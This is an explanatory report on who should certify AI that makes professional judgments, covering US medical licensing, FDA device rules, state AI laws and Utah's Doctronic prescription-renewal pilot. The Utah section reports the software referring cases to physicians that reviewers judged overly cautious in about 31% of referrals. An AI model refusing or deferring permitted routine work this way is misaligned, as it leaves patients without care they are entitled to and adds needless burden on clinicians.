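# Who should certify AI that makes professional judgments in medicine, law and the military

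## What does a professional license do, and how does approving a product differ?

Doctors, lawyers and military officers make decisions that affect other people, who usually cannot check them. In the United States, a license gives a doctor or lawyer legal permission to do work that the state forbids to everyone without one. The armed forces instead commission their officers and hold them accountable through the chain of command. For equipment, a regulator approves the product and mostly does not regulate the person using it.

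AI systems blur that division. They draft legal advice, sift military intelligence and, in Utah, renew prescriptions, yet companies build, sell and update them as software. Regulators, professions and developers disagree about whether to treat these systems as practitioners, as products or as something that needs its own rules. Each approach would involve certification, a formal finding by a responsible body that a person or system is fit for a defined use. A license is one form of certification, and it serves more purposes than it appears to.

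### The parts of a license

Medicine shows the parts of a license most clearly. Each state has a licensing board, a public body usually made up mostly of doctors, which decides who may practice. *About Physician Licensure*, published by the boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), lists the requirements. Every board requires a medical degree, a pass in a national examination and at least one year of supervised hospital training after medical school, so even a doctor with excellent exam results cannot practice alone without first treating patients under supervision. Some states require two or three years of this training. Boards also ask about health, criminal convictions and past malpractice cases. Most candidates take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts, taken between medical school and the years of hospital training.

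A license also has a scope of practice, meaning the tasks, patients and degree of independence it covers. For nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the scope can be narrow and may include an agreement with a supervising doctor. For doctors it is very broad. The FSMB describes their license as one for the "general, undifferentiated practice of medicine", so it allows a dermatologist to deliver a baby. The constraints that prevent this are mostly outside the license, such as hospitals, insurers and the fear of a lawsuit.

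Doctors must renew their licenses every year or two, and nearly all states make them show that they have kept up their education. Between renewals, the board relies on complaints from patients, hospitals, colleagues or other boards. It can then investigate, hold a hearing and impose a penalty. The FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists reprimands, fines, compulsory courses, probation, restrictions (such as losing the power to prescribe), suspension and revocation. The doctor has a right to due process, though a board can suspend a license at once if patients are in immediate danger. Many doctors hold licenses in several states, so when one board disciplines a doctor, the FSMB alerts the others within 24 hours.

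Lawyers go through a similar sequence, usually under the state's highest court. They earn a law degree, pass a bar examination and a character check, and can then be disciplined if things go wrong. Most states do not require supervised practice.

There are two further controls besides the license. One is credentialing, the employer's own check on a practitioner. A hospital does not have to let a licensed doctor practice there. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2019) requires the medical staff of hospitals in the federal Medicare program to examine each candidate's credentials, appraise members periodically and set criteria for privileges, the specific things a given doctor may do in that hospital. Hospitals must also consult the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a confidential federal file on practitioners, when someone applies and every two years after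 that. They must report to it any professional review action that cuts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days. According to the NPDB's *Hospitals*, they must also report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation. Law firms check their lawyers through hiring and supervision, with far less paperwork.

The hospital rules on remote doctors are relevant to AI, though they weren't written with it in mind, because they already cover one practitioner working in many places at once. A hospital that uses remote doctors by video may rely on another hospital's vetting of them. The doctors must hold a license that the patient's state recognizes, and the hospital using them must report every complaint and adverse event that results from the remote service to the hospital that vetted them.

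The other control is the malpractice suit. Courts hold professionals to a standard of care, the level expected of a competent member of the profession. Falling below it is negligence, and negligence that causes harm is malpractice. A suit compensates the person already hurt, while a board tries to protect future patients or clients, and the two often reach different results. The FSMB warns that insurers sometimes settle for reasons that have little to do with fault, and may do so without consulting the doctor. Even so, some boards open an investigation once a doctor's settlements reach a certain number.

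All of this depends on identifying an individual. The NPDB records malpractice payments only under individual practitioners, not organizations, and the boards' alerts work because a doctor remains the same person after moving from Ohio to Texas.

### Why American medicine adopted licenses

Much of this did not exist in the late nineteenth century. Wood, in *The Education of Physicians and Dentists* (1891), complained that some states let anyone set up as a doctor. Others left the decision to the medical colleges, and almost any small group of physicians could found a college, sell training, and examine its own students in private.

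By then, states were restricting who could practice medicine. West Virginia required every practitioner to show a degree from a reputable college, ten years of practice in the state, or a pass in an examination by its board of health. F. M. Dent, who was convicted of practicing illegally, appealed to the US Supreme Court and lost. According to *States May Regulate Medical Practice* (1889), the court reasoned that a state may protect its people from ignorance and incapacity as well as fraud, as long as its requirements suit the profession and an applicant can meet them through reasonable study.

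That settled the states' power but did little to improve the medical colleges. In 1910 Abraham Flexner, an educator who was not a doctor, surveyed the 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation and found many of them poor. The Flexner Report urged higher standards for admission and graduation, and the reforms that followed gave the states a fairly uniform set of requirements to rely on. Critics have since blamed the report for changes that made medicine harder to enter for Black and women students, and economists have long suspected that licensing protects practitioners' incomes as well as patients.

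Eric Bressman, a health-policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, sees the same disorder in today's market for medical AI, where companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator that these are adequate, and promise to study performance later (*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, 2026). He concludes that AI needs licensing based on national standards. History supports the need for national standards better than the need for licensing. In the two decades between the Dent ruling and Flexner's survey, the United States had both licensing laws and bad doctors, because a license is only as good as the training and testing behind it.

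### Approving a product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, from tongue depressors to pacemakers and some software. Its permission to sell a device is called a device authorization. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, the process starts from the device's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what it is for, and the FDA's requirements are meant to ensure that the device is safe and effective for that use.

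How much the maker must prove depends on the device's risk. The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* sorts devices into three classes. Most in Class I need no review before sale. Most in Class II need a filing called a 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Most in Class III, the riskiest, need premarket approval, which requires clinical data. The 510(k) route would be unusual in a profession, since people can't qualify as doctors by showing that they are similar to one already practicing.

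The maker still has duties after the sale. It must run a quality system that covers design and manufacture, label the device properly, and report certain malfunctions and any death or serious injury the device may have caused or contributed to. If the maker changes the design, it must check the device again, and if the change is big enough, the device must go back to the FDA. Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products, so anyone hurt by a defect can sue.

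The FDA regulates medical devices but not the doctors who use them, who are regulated by state medical boards. A doctor may lawfully use an authorized device for a purpose its label doesn't mention.

### One prescription under both schemes

A woman in her fifties has run out of her prescription for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The drug went through product approval long ago, but keeping her on it is a judgment, if usually a small one. It depends on whether her blood pressure is under control, whether her last blood test showed healthy kidneys and a normal level of potassium, whether she has started another medicine that interacts badly with it, and whether she has noticed any swelling of the lips or tongue.

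Suppose a nurse practitioner renews a patient's prescription. Her license and its scope make the renewal lawful, and the clinic checked her record before hiring her. If she overlooks a high potassium result and the patient ends up in the hospital, the patient can complain to the nurse's board and sue, and the clinic can stop her from prescribing. Nobody had to list in advance what the patient might bring up, so if the patient mentions that she has barely slept since her mother died, the nurse can deal with that in the same visit under the same license.

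Suppose instead that software makes the decision and the FDA treats it as a device. The developer, the company that builds the software, first states its intended use, which is to renew lisinopril at an unchanged dose for adults with a recent normal blood test. The developer tests the software for that use and submits the results to the FDA. Once the FDA authorizes the device, the clinic becomes its deployer, the organization that uses it. If the software overlooks the high potassium result and the patient is injured, the developer must report the injury, look for the fault and fix it, and the patient may have a product liability claim. The intended use doesn't cover the patient's bad nights since the funeral, so the patient needs a person for those.

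Licensing and device approval tend to catch different problems. A result missed by a nurse looks like one person's lapse, but the same miss by software is evidence about every clinic that runs it. Reporting rules for devices exist to collect that kind of evidence. Licensing copes better with situations nobody foresaw. In Utah, it is already unclear which scheme governs software that renews prescriptions. State officials treat the renewals as medical practice, which states regulate, while Bressman reads the FDA's own guidance as making the software a device.

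### Why a general-purpose model fits neither

Narrow software goes through the product route without much difficulty. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images and underlies today's chatbots. The difference is largely one of breadth. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that most of the authorized tools do a single well-defined task, while a generative model can work across the whole of medicine. A developer can test the lisinopril sentence, but "answers whatever the patient asks" is much harder to test. The FDA acknowledged this problem in a discussion paper, writing that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026,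 *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Like people, AI models can do more than any examination can cover, which seems to support licensing them. Licensing boards test people on a sample of the work and trust that they can do the rest. Long experience supports that trust in people, but there is no such experience with AI models. Bressman, who favors licensing the models, says that passing a board-style examination is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model may excel at the questions and still invent facts or tell users what they want to hear.

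A model also differs from a practitioner in the ways that make it a product. Its owner can run thousands of copies at once, so a flaw or its repair reaches every clinic on the same day. It can also change quickly. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that under the device rules a design change triggers a new check after release, whereas a generative system may change continuously, or its performance may drift without deliberate modification.

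The company that sells a medical AI tool does not always control the model inside it. One firm may build the underlying model, another adapt it and others add plug-ins. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, sees no clear regulatory accountability in that arrangement. The FDA is asking how device makers could detect and respond to third-party updates to the underlying model, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington. Nurse licensing does not face this problem, because a supplier cannot change a nurse's judgment overnight with an update.

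### How the military differs

The armed forces qualify their own people and approve their own weapons. No outside board licenses army officers. The service recruits, trains and commissions them, then qualifies them for particular posts. Military doctors and lawyers are a partial exception, since they hold state licenses like their civilian colleagues. Authority runs down a chain of command, so a commander can delegate a decision to a subordinate and take it back the same day. A court-martial can do what a licensing board does and more. Weapons go through a separate legal review before the force uses them.

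An AI system that recommends targets fits neither of these two tracks well, and a chatbot has the same problem in medicine. The military acquires the system as equipment, but it does the work of a staff officer. Unlike medicine and law, the military has no patient or client who can file a complaint, and the people hurt by a bad decision can seldom sue, so the institution that fields the system also judges it.

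### Four answers

Proposals for certifying AI that makes professional judgments come down to four.

- A licensed human stays responsible. The AI system drafts or recommends, and a qualified person must approve the output before it takes effect, a rule known as human sign-off. In the military the qualified person is an officer with the authority to decide. Existing law would need the least change.
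- A board licenses the AI system itself. Bressman and colleagues argue for this in medicine, with a test for entry, a supervised trial, a defined scope and the possibility of losing the license.
- A regulator approves the AI system as a product, and its developer has to prove that it works. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the developer to answer for its safety and performance as well, and were lobbying the FDA to that effect in October 2026, as Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). The FDA has floated a version of product review that borrows its idea of competency from the way physicians train.
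- A new body takes on the job. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel want Congress to set up an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, and Bergman told Penn LDI that its certification should bind the states.

Licensing and product approval can be combined. Bergman's office would itself issue licenses, and a regulator could approve an AI product on the condition that a doctor signs off on every case.

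## Who decides today whether AI may treat patients?

In the United States, no single body decides whether AI may treat patients, because the FDA authorizes devices and the states license practitioners. Under federal drug law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law. Software would therefore need a state's permission to prescribe, and its developer might also need FDA authorization.

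This arrangement leaves gaps. A company can keep a health chatbot outside FDA oversight by being careful about what it claims the product does. Medical boards usually enforce their rules by threatening to revoke a license, which a chatbot doesn't have. The FDA has so far left consumer chatbots mostly alone, while state legislatures have begun to pass laws about them.

### When software counts as a device

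A product is legally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing one, according to the statutory definition reprinted in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*. *Step 1*, the opening page of the FDA's online guide for software developers, tells them to apply this test to each function of a product separately, so one app can contain a device and several features that are not devices.

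Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, so it also depends on how the company markets it. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA filings, writes in *Is my software a medical device?* that OpenAI has limited its claims for ChatGPT Health enough to keep it in the general wellness category, which spares it an FDA review. Innolitics concludes that the category depends on a product's claims rather than its capability, though it suspects that the political climate also helped OpenAI.

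The rule works well for a thermometer, which has one obvious use, but a model that can discuss any illness has no single obvious use, so its developer can largely choose one. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous applications of generative AI for health. They reach the public without FDA review, while a company that states a medical purpose has to give the agency evidence for its product.

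### The exemption for software that advises clinicians

Some software with a plainly medical purpose also escapes. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed five categories of software from the definition of a device. One of them covers clinical decision support, which is software that advises a health professional about a patient's care. The FDA, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

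1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a monitor.
2. It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations. On the FDA's reading, it must not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

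The lisinopril renewal shows how fine the distinctions are. Each row below describes software a clinic might use for the same patient and drug.

| What the software does | Treatment under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|
| Warns the nurse practitioner that another of the patient's drugs interacts with lisinopril | Not a device |
| Recommends renewal to the nurse practitioner and shows the blood test and guideline behind the advice | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if renewal is the only clinically appropriate option |
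| Works out the potassium level from a blood analyzer's raw signal | Device |
| Recommends renewal directly to the patient | Device |
| Renews the prescription itself | Outside the exemption, because it replaces the professional's judgment |

The second row dates from January 2026. Until then, under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option to avoid the device rules, even when only one was sensible. The FDA dropped that requirement without seeking public comment, as the National Law Review noted. It did so by promising not to enforce the rules against software that offers only one option, and it can withdraw that promise. Only Congress can widen the exemption itself.

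The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can avoid the device rules, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours can't. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the advice and will tend to accept it, which is automation bias. The law firm Cooley calls this point controversial, since doctors make urgent decisions all the time. Its *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that the FDA supports the concern with a single article from 2004, published by an aeronautics institute.

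Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, objected to the older guidance on broader grounds. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), he argued that adding AI to a hospital's electronic records could turn the whole record system into a medical device, because the AI drew on several kinds of data at once. Vendors, he argued, would then leave out the useful features. He wanted the FDA to look at how software presents its analysis instead of guessing how clinicians would use it. The 2026 guidance includes part of what he wanted but keeps the FDA's concerns about urgency and automation bias.

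His argument has a weak point. Congress exempted this software because a professional can check it, so the exemption's safety depends on how well professionals do so. A developer can show that its software displays its reasons, but the software's label cannot show whether a busy clinician reads them.

### Has the FDA authorized a generative model?

Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI model. MedTech Dive later counted none either, but one company's announcement seems to contradict both.

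On June 25, 2026, the California start-up UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The software talks to people with type 2 diabetes about their insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the clearance, dated December 23, 2025, and classes the product as a drug dose calculator.

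The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how UpDoc's insulin software works. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the software uses the clinician's rule to compute the next dose. UpDoc submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product without dangerous mistakes, but no clinical trial. The FDA found the software substantially equivalent to an older insulin program, d-Nav.

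The FDA does not mention a language model in the summary. It lists a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service", and any later update must keep the dosing deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Both accounts can therefore be right, because a language model may handle the conversation while conventional software sets the dose under a clinician's orders. Bressman's point still holds in the sense that matters most here, because the FDA has not authorized a generative model to make a clinical judgment.

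UpDoc's clearance also includes one way to handle software that changes after approval, a predetermined change control plan in which the FDA agrees in advance to certain kinds of update. UpDoc may add languages or new insulin products, and may change the maximum dose that a clinician can enter, if every test passes. Such a list is much harder to write for a general-purpose model that another company retrains than for a dose calculator.

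The FDA's plans for that kind of model are at an early stage. Its August discussion paper drew hundreds of comments from patients, providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The FDA suggests rating risk on two scales, one for how far the software goes, from offering information to acting on its own, and one for how much harm a wrong output could do. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Developers of the underlying models could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite in their own applications, but the device makers would still have to evaluate the finished product.

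The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not explain which generative functions are devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require, Covington notes. The FDA states on the paper's web page that the paper also does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority for these ideas. Formal policy could take years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

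Many companies have responded by avoiding products that the device rules cover. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on the market are limited to work that does not trigger those rules, such as administration. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. The exceptions include companies in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets them collect data from real patients without prior authorization. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone.

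### What the states forbid

Limbic's agent does much the same work that seven states now bar chatbots from doing. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states, though these laws differ in what they forbid. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports these figures from the consultancy Manatt Health.

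Some state laws protect professional titles. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from using terms or letters that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Pennsylvania has sued over a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed doctor, and New York has a bill on chatbots that pose as professionals. False claims of this kind are fairly easy to prove, because they appear in the transcript and nobody has to judge the medical advice itself. But a chatbot clearly labeled as AI can give the same bad advice without breaking a title law.

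Other laws forbid AI from treating patients, however the product is labeled. They have mainly targeted therapy, perhaps because the conversation is the treatment, and no pharmacist or surgeon stands between the software and the patient. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada.

State "bans" on AI therapy differ in what they prohibit. An Illinois law of August 2025 reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for paperwork and similar support but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Nevada's law, passed two months earlier, also restricts therapists' use of AI, but it regulates companies mainly by forbidding them to claim that their AI can provide mental health care. For companies, that makes it closer to a title law.

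A state that bans AI therapy will have trouble defining it. A product sold as a therapist is easy to classify, but most people who discuss their troubles with AI probably use a general chatbot. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. The state has to decide whether a chatbot's sympathetic reply about a divorce is therapy, and it can't expect the developer to stop people from bringing up the subject.

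Other laws let AI do the work only if a clinician is involved. Under a California law in force since 2025, health insurers may use AI when they review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. This is the easiest of these laws for companies to accept, because they can still sell the product as long as a qualified person signs off.

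A developer that operates nationally has to deal with all of this at once. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, expects a patchwork of state rules for the next year or two. He told Tanner that companies may decide smaller states are "not worth it". In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate left it out of its version of the bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he saw as obstructing national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the therapy bans stand unless Congress or a court overturns them.

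### The doctors' association and the medical boards

In June 2026 the House of Delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, voted that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously, according to the AMA's account of the meeting. One resolution committed the association to lobby for laws under which AI tools work "at the direction of the treating physician", in the wording reprinted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). The delegates also opposed insurers using AI in place of a physician's review, and asked for an audit whenever such a system changes significantly.

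The AMA's June policies were about supervision. In November it took up licensing and announced the result under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". The idea had been circulating since at least March, when *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a draft resolution for the June meeting, proposed two model laws. One would stop AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care. The other would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". The second seems slightly misdirected because the FSMB doesn't license anyone, though it writes policies for the state boards that do.

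The AMA's older policy, reprinted with that draft, requires more than human oversight. It calls for a "qualified human" at set points in any clinical decision that AI influences, and defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. The nurse practitioner who lawfully renews lisinopril would not count. An association of doctors has an obvious interest in that definition. Requiring skill at the task is sound, because a person who could not do it unaided is badly placed to catch mistakes in it. But a nurse practitioner who renews blood-pressure prescriptions every week has that skill.

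The AMA still supports product regulation. It has asked the FDA for risk-based oversight of generative AI, and it published its own governance framework in October.

State medical boards have approached AI mostly through the doctors they already license. In guidance its delegates adopted in 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advised boards to hold doctors responsible for decisions made with AI, and to expect them to give a reason for following or rejecting the software's advice. Boards can do this with their existing powers, but the approach does not protect patients who get advice from AI with no doctor involved.

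### A bill to let AI prescribe

A bill in Congress conflicts with the AMA's position. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) in January 2025. It would count AI among the practitioners who may prescribe under federal drug law if the state has authorized the AI to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized it as a device.

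The bill would therefore keep the present division of labor and require AI to satisfy both parts of it. It would not create any AI prescribers by itself, because each state would have to choose to allow them. Supporters have started work at the state level too. Tyroch's resolution mentions the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas, which has written a model state law for an autonomous AI provider.

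The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and in March 2026 Tyroch still listed it only as introduced. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Britain, the European Union and China

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software as a device, and the General Medical Council licenses doctors. Both are national bodies, so the rules on medical practice do not vary by state as they do in the United States. British law also limits prescribing to certain registered professionals, so software cannot legally prescribe. Since 2024 the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a program in which developers test difficult products under its supervision. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

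The European Union leaves the organization of medical care to its member states but regulates the software. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent body must assess products in these classes before sale. Software that advises a clinician has no general exemption, so the program in the second row of the table, which the FDA would leave alone, would need an outside assessment in Europe. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need this assessment, including human oversight and controls on data quality. Legislators originally set these duties to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

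China has the clearest rule on prescribing. The National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules for online medical care bar AI software from replacing a doctor. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription, and the rules expressly forbid clinics to use AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Developers may still sell diagnostic software in China with the device regulator's approval. But an online clinic would break the law if its software renewed prescriptions autonomously, a stage Utah's pilot has not yet reached.

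## What has happened in Utah, where software may renew prescriptions?

Software made by the start-up Doctronic may renew prescriptions in Utah, but so far a licensed practitioner has approved every renewal. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce described the program as the first in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions. If the early results satisfy officials, the software will renew prescriptions autonomously and physicians will check its work afterward.

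### A contract instead of a license

Utah allowed the software to renew prescriptions by signing a contract, without licensing the software or changing the state's law on who may prescribe. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the state's Department of Commerce and let it relax state rules for one company at a time, for a limited period, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. To relax a rule, the office needs the consent of the agency that enforces it, which for prescriptions is the Division of Professional Licensing. Margaret Busse, who heads the department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped to learn where AI could responsibly handle low-risk care, cut costs and widen access.

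The two agencies and Doctronic signed on October 23 and 24, 2025, for 12 months. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which carries their signatures despite its title, the AI may authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription. As long as Doctronic keeps to the agreed safety plan, the Division will not enforce:

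- the ban on unlicensed practice, as it applies to the software's renewals
- parts of the telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients
- the rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, for a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber

Doctronic must obey federal law and all privacy laws, and injured patients can still sue. Either the office or the company can end the arrangement at any time for any reason, so Doctronic has far less protection than a doctor whose license is under threat.

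The Division has agreed not to discipline a physician merely for lending her name to the software's renewals. That promise is hard to reconcile with the state's public account of the pilots. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that every refill goes out under a physician's license, which puts an accountable practitioner behind every order, and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". A patient could still sue the physician, but her license would not be at risk in the way a nurse practitioner's is when he renews a drug himself. The promise will matter more if the software starts to act alone, because a physician who reviews each renewal is doing more than lending her name.

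### One renewal from start to finish

Lisinopril is among the roughly 190 drugs on the agreement's list, so the woman who has run out of it could use the service. The agreement sets out the steps:

1. She asks for a renewal, and Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain.
2. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside service.
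3. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
4. The software queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician.
5. It asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the drug calls for.
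6. It applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician.
7. For now, a physician reviews the recommendation before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

In January 2026 the company charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit to patients whose requests the software did not clear, according to Medical Economics (2026).

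The blood tests in step 5 are a problem for this patient because a Surescripts record mainly shows what pharmacies have dispensed. The software can ask whether she has had the tests, but unless Doctronic also obtains her medical record, it has to rely on her account of the results.

### Who checks the software

The checks loosen in phases. The original agreement had physicians review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, then review every decision afterward for the next 1,000 patients, and then review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The office has since made the first phase stricter. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to the next phase, so a good record with blood-pressure pills does not loosen the checks on antidepressants. Even so, 250 cases are too few to reveal rare errors.

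The plan for the second phase is less clear. According to the state, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it, but according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company samples 10% of cases at that stage.

The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, which rules out opioid painkillers and ADHD stimulants. Doctronic also left out all injectables, including some diabetes drugs it would like to add later. The software may renew ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

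Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but as signed it set no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI passes only if physicians agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

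Bressman's complaint that companies in this market choose their own benchmarks is therefore partly justified here. The office replies that companies can only propose benchmarks, which regulators must approve. But the safety plan attached to the agreement is Doctronic's own proposal, and it includes the company's claim to have built the world's best AI health assistant. The office plans to have third-party evaluators vet new proposals.

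### The company's evidence and the first results

When Doctronic applied, its main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that compared its AI with board-certified clinicians. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnosis in 81%. The gap suggests that many urgent-care complaints get similar treatment whatever the exact diagnosis, which makes agreement on treatment fairly easy to reach.

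An urgent-care clinician treats a new complaint, often with a short course of medicine, and can do much of that from the patient's account. Someone renewing lisinopril instead has to decide whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does, and the reason to stop may show up only in a blood test. The study shows that the software can hold a medical conversation and reach conventional conclusions, but it is weak evidence that the software will detect when a long-term drug has become unsafe.

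The pilot's own data are more relevant, though thin. In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. The figure rose to 97% when agreement by either physician was counted. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cited the 97% figure and called the results "very reasonable".

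The 97% somewhat overstates the software's performance. Nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved, so the second opinion could only raise the score. Doctronic's software would have missed Legion's 98% mark with or without the second opinion. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare noted. The state has since begun an independent review.

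The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers judged this correct 69% of the time and overly cautious the rest. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The office maintains that its agreements give companies no incentive to escalate fewer cases. That seems doubtful if each patient the software turns away can get a free visit with a doctor whom Doctronic pays. Tuning would also mean that the reviewed cases came from an earlier version of the software.

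About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. The company rated its software's disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risks at worst. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

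### The medical board objects

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, although the agencies had signed it more than two months before the public announcement. They also disputed that renewals are routine, arguing that each one is a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects or new interactions, and that patients who miss that check may spend years on a drug that no longer suits them.

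The agencies refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. They suggested in a footnote that writing the letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the state's open-meetings law.

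The state had the better argument about suspension, since patients were getting a physician's decision either way, but it had no good answer on consultation. The office later removed two drugs from the approved list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. It decided to remove flecainide after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. The experts who vetted the list before launch had left both drugs on it.

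National physicians' groups worried mainly about what would come after the first phase. John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, told Fortune that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, acknowledged that physicians were reviewing the renewals for now, but objected to any plan for an AI system to approve them without a physician's review at the time of approval.

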